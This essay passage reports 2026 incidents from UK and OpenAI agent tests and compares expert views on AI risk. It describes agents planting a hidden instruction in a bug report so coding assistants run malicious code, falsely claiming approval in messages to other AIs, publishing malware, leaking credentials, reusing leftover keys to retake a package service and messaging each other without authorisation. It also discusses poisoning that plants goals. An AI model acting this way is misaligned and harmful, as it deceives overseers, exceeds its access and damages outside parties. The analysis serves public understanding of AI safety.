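Poisoned training data might give a model a harmful goal instead of a fixed response, though the poisoning experiments so far haven't tested this. If it worked, the attacker would not have to plan the details, because a capable agent with the planted goal would have the usual reasons to seek access and resources and could work out how to get them. Investigators might struggle to tell whether the goal came from an attacker or from a badly chosen reward.

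Misaligned agents can also be a source of harmful content on the internet. In the UK tests, Mythos 5 hid an instruction in a bug report so that coding assistants would run its malicious code. It also left a message for the next AI, falsely claiming that the project had approved the code. The package it published during Anthropic's tests was ordinary malware and infected real computers. Another company's agent could have picked up any of these without knowing that an AI had made them.

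Agents also used material left behind by agents in separate runs. In the UK tests, one agent deliberately published the login details of its own GitHub account and left written instructions for others working on the same challenge. Later agents found and used such material. At OpenAI, agents running on a different unreleased model found code and a key left over from the earlier attack and used them to regain control of the package service. In each case, the agents used the material because it helped with their task. It didn't need to copy itself, unlike the self-copying prompts that researchers have built.

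OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for each other in May, during training, and sometimes received rewards for work that depended on unauthorised communication. OpenAI says these rewards reinforced the habit, and that the research model trained while a message board was available. Text that agents wrote for each other may therefore have helped to shape a later model's weights and dispositions, with no attacker involved.

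Attackers can also exploit agents that trust messages from other agents. The message board had no system for checking who had written a message. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some started to add digital signatures, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it. Outsiders couldn't easily post on that board because it was inside OpenAI's systems, but the agents in the UK tests left their messages on GitHub, where anybody could have added a false one.

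### Which danger comes first?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rank misalignment far above every other danger from AI. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that current methods can't reliably give an AI the goals its makers choose, and that a superhuman AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone in pursuing them. On this view, it would make little difference whether a careful company or a criminal had built it. Their conclusion depends on an AI becoming far more capable than the people trying to stop it, and the incidents of 2026 can't show whether that will happen.

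Paul Christiano, until recently head of AI safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, makes a narrower claim that these incidents support better. According to Transformer, he wrote in August that "Modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent" and that developers will probably train more powerful models that take unintended actions to succeed at their tasks. He did not rank this problem against others.

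Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a 2025 interview that most of the risks from AI, and all the short-term ones, come from people misusing it. He treats an AI that no longer needs humans as a separate danger that is real but further off. On this view, a criminal who plants instructions for an agent is a more urgent concern than the agent's own aims, because criminals already have harmful goals and lack only the means.

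People who work on security tend to stress ordinary carelessness. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, was most surprised that AISI had placed no limits on its agents' internet access. With open access and disabled safeguards, he found the attacks "entirely unsurprising". Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told Axios that when safety testing depends on the test environment to contain the model, the weak point is the environment and not the model. Better barriers would have prevented most of the damage. But weak barriers don't explain why the agents tried to get past them, and OpenAI's agents overcame several that its engineers had expected to hold.

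In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus objects to the habit of fixing such problems only after they appear. He expects more incidents like this because nothing guarantees that future models won't find unknown security flaws in the same way.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called catastrophic misalignment the most speculative of the major risks. They expect that if a system pursues its goals in harmful ways, people will notice while it is doing minor jobs, before anyone trusts it with important ones. They would put more effort into making society resilient, for instance by strengthening computer security, which helps whether an attack comes from a criminal or from an AI acting alone. The 2026 incidents partly support their view, because testing did reveal the agents' flaws. But the tests also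 harmed outside companies, and OpenAI restarted its tests two days after staff had found that agents had taken control of the package service.
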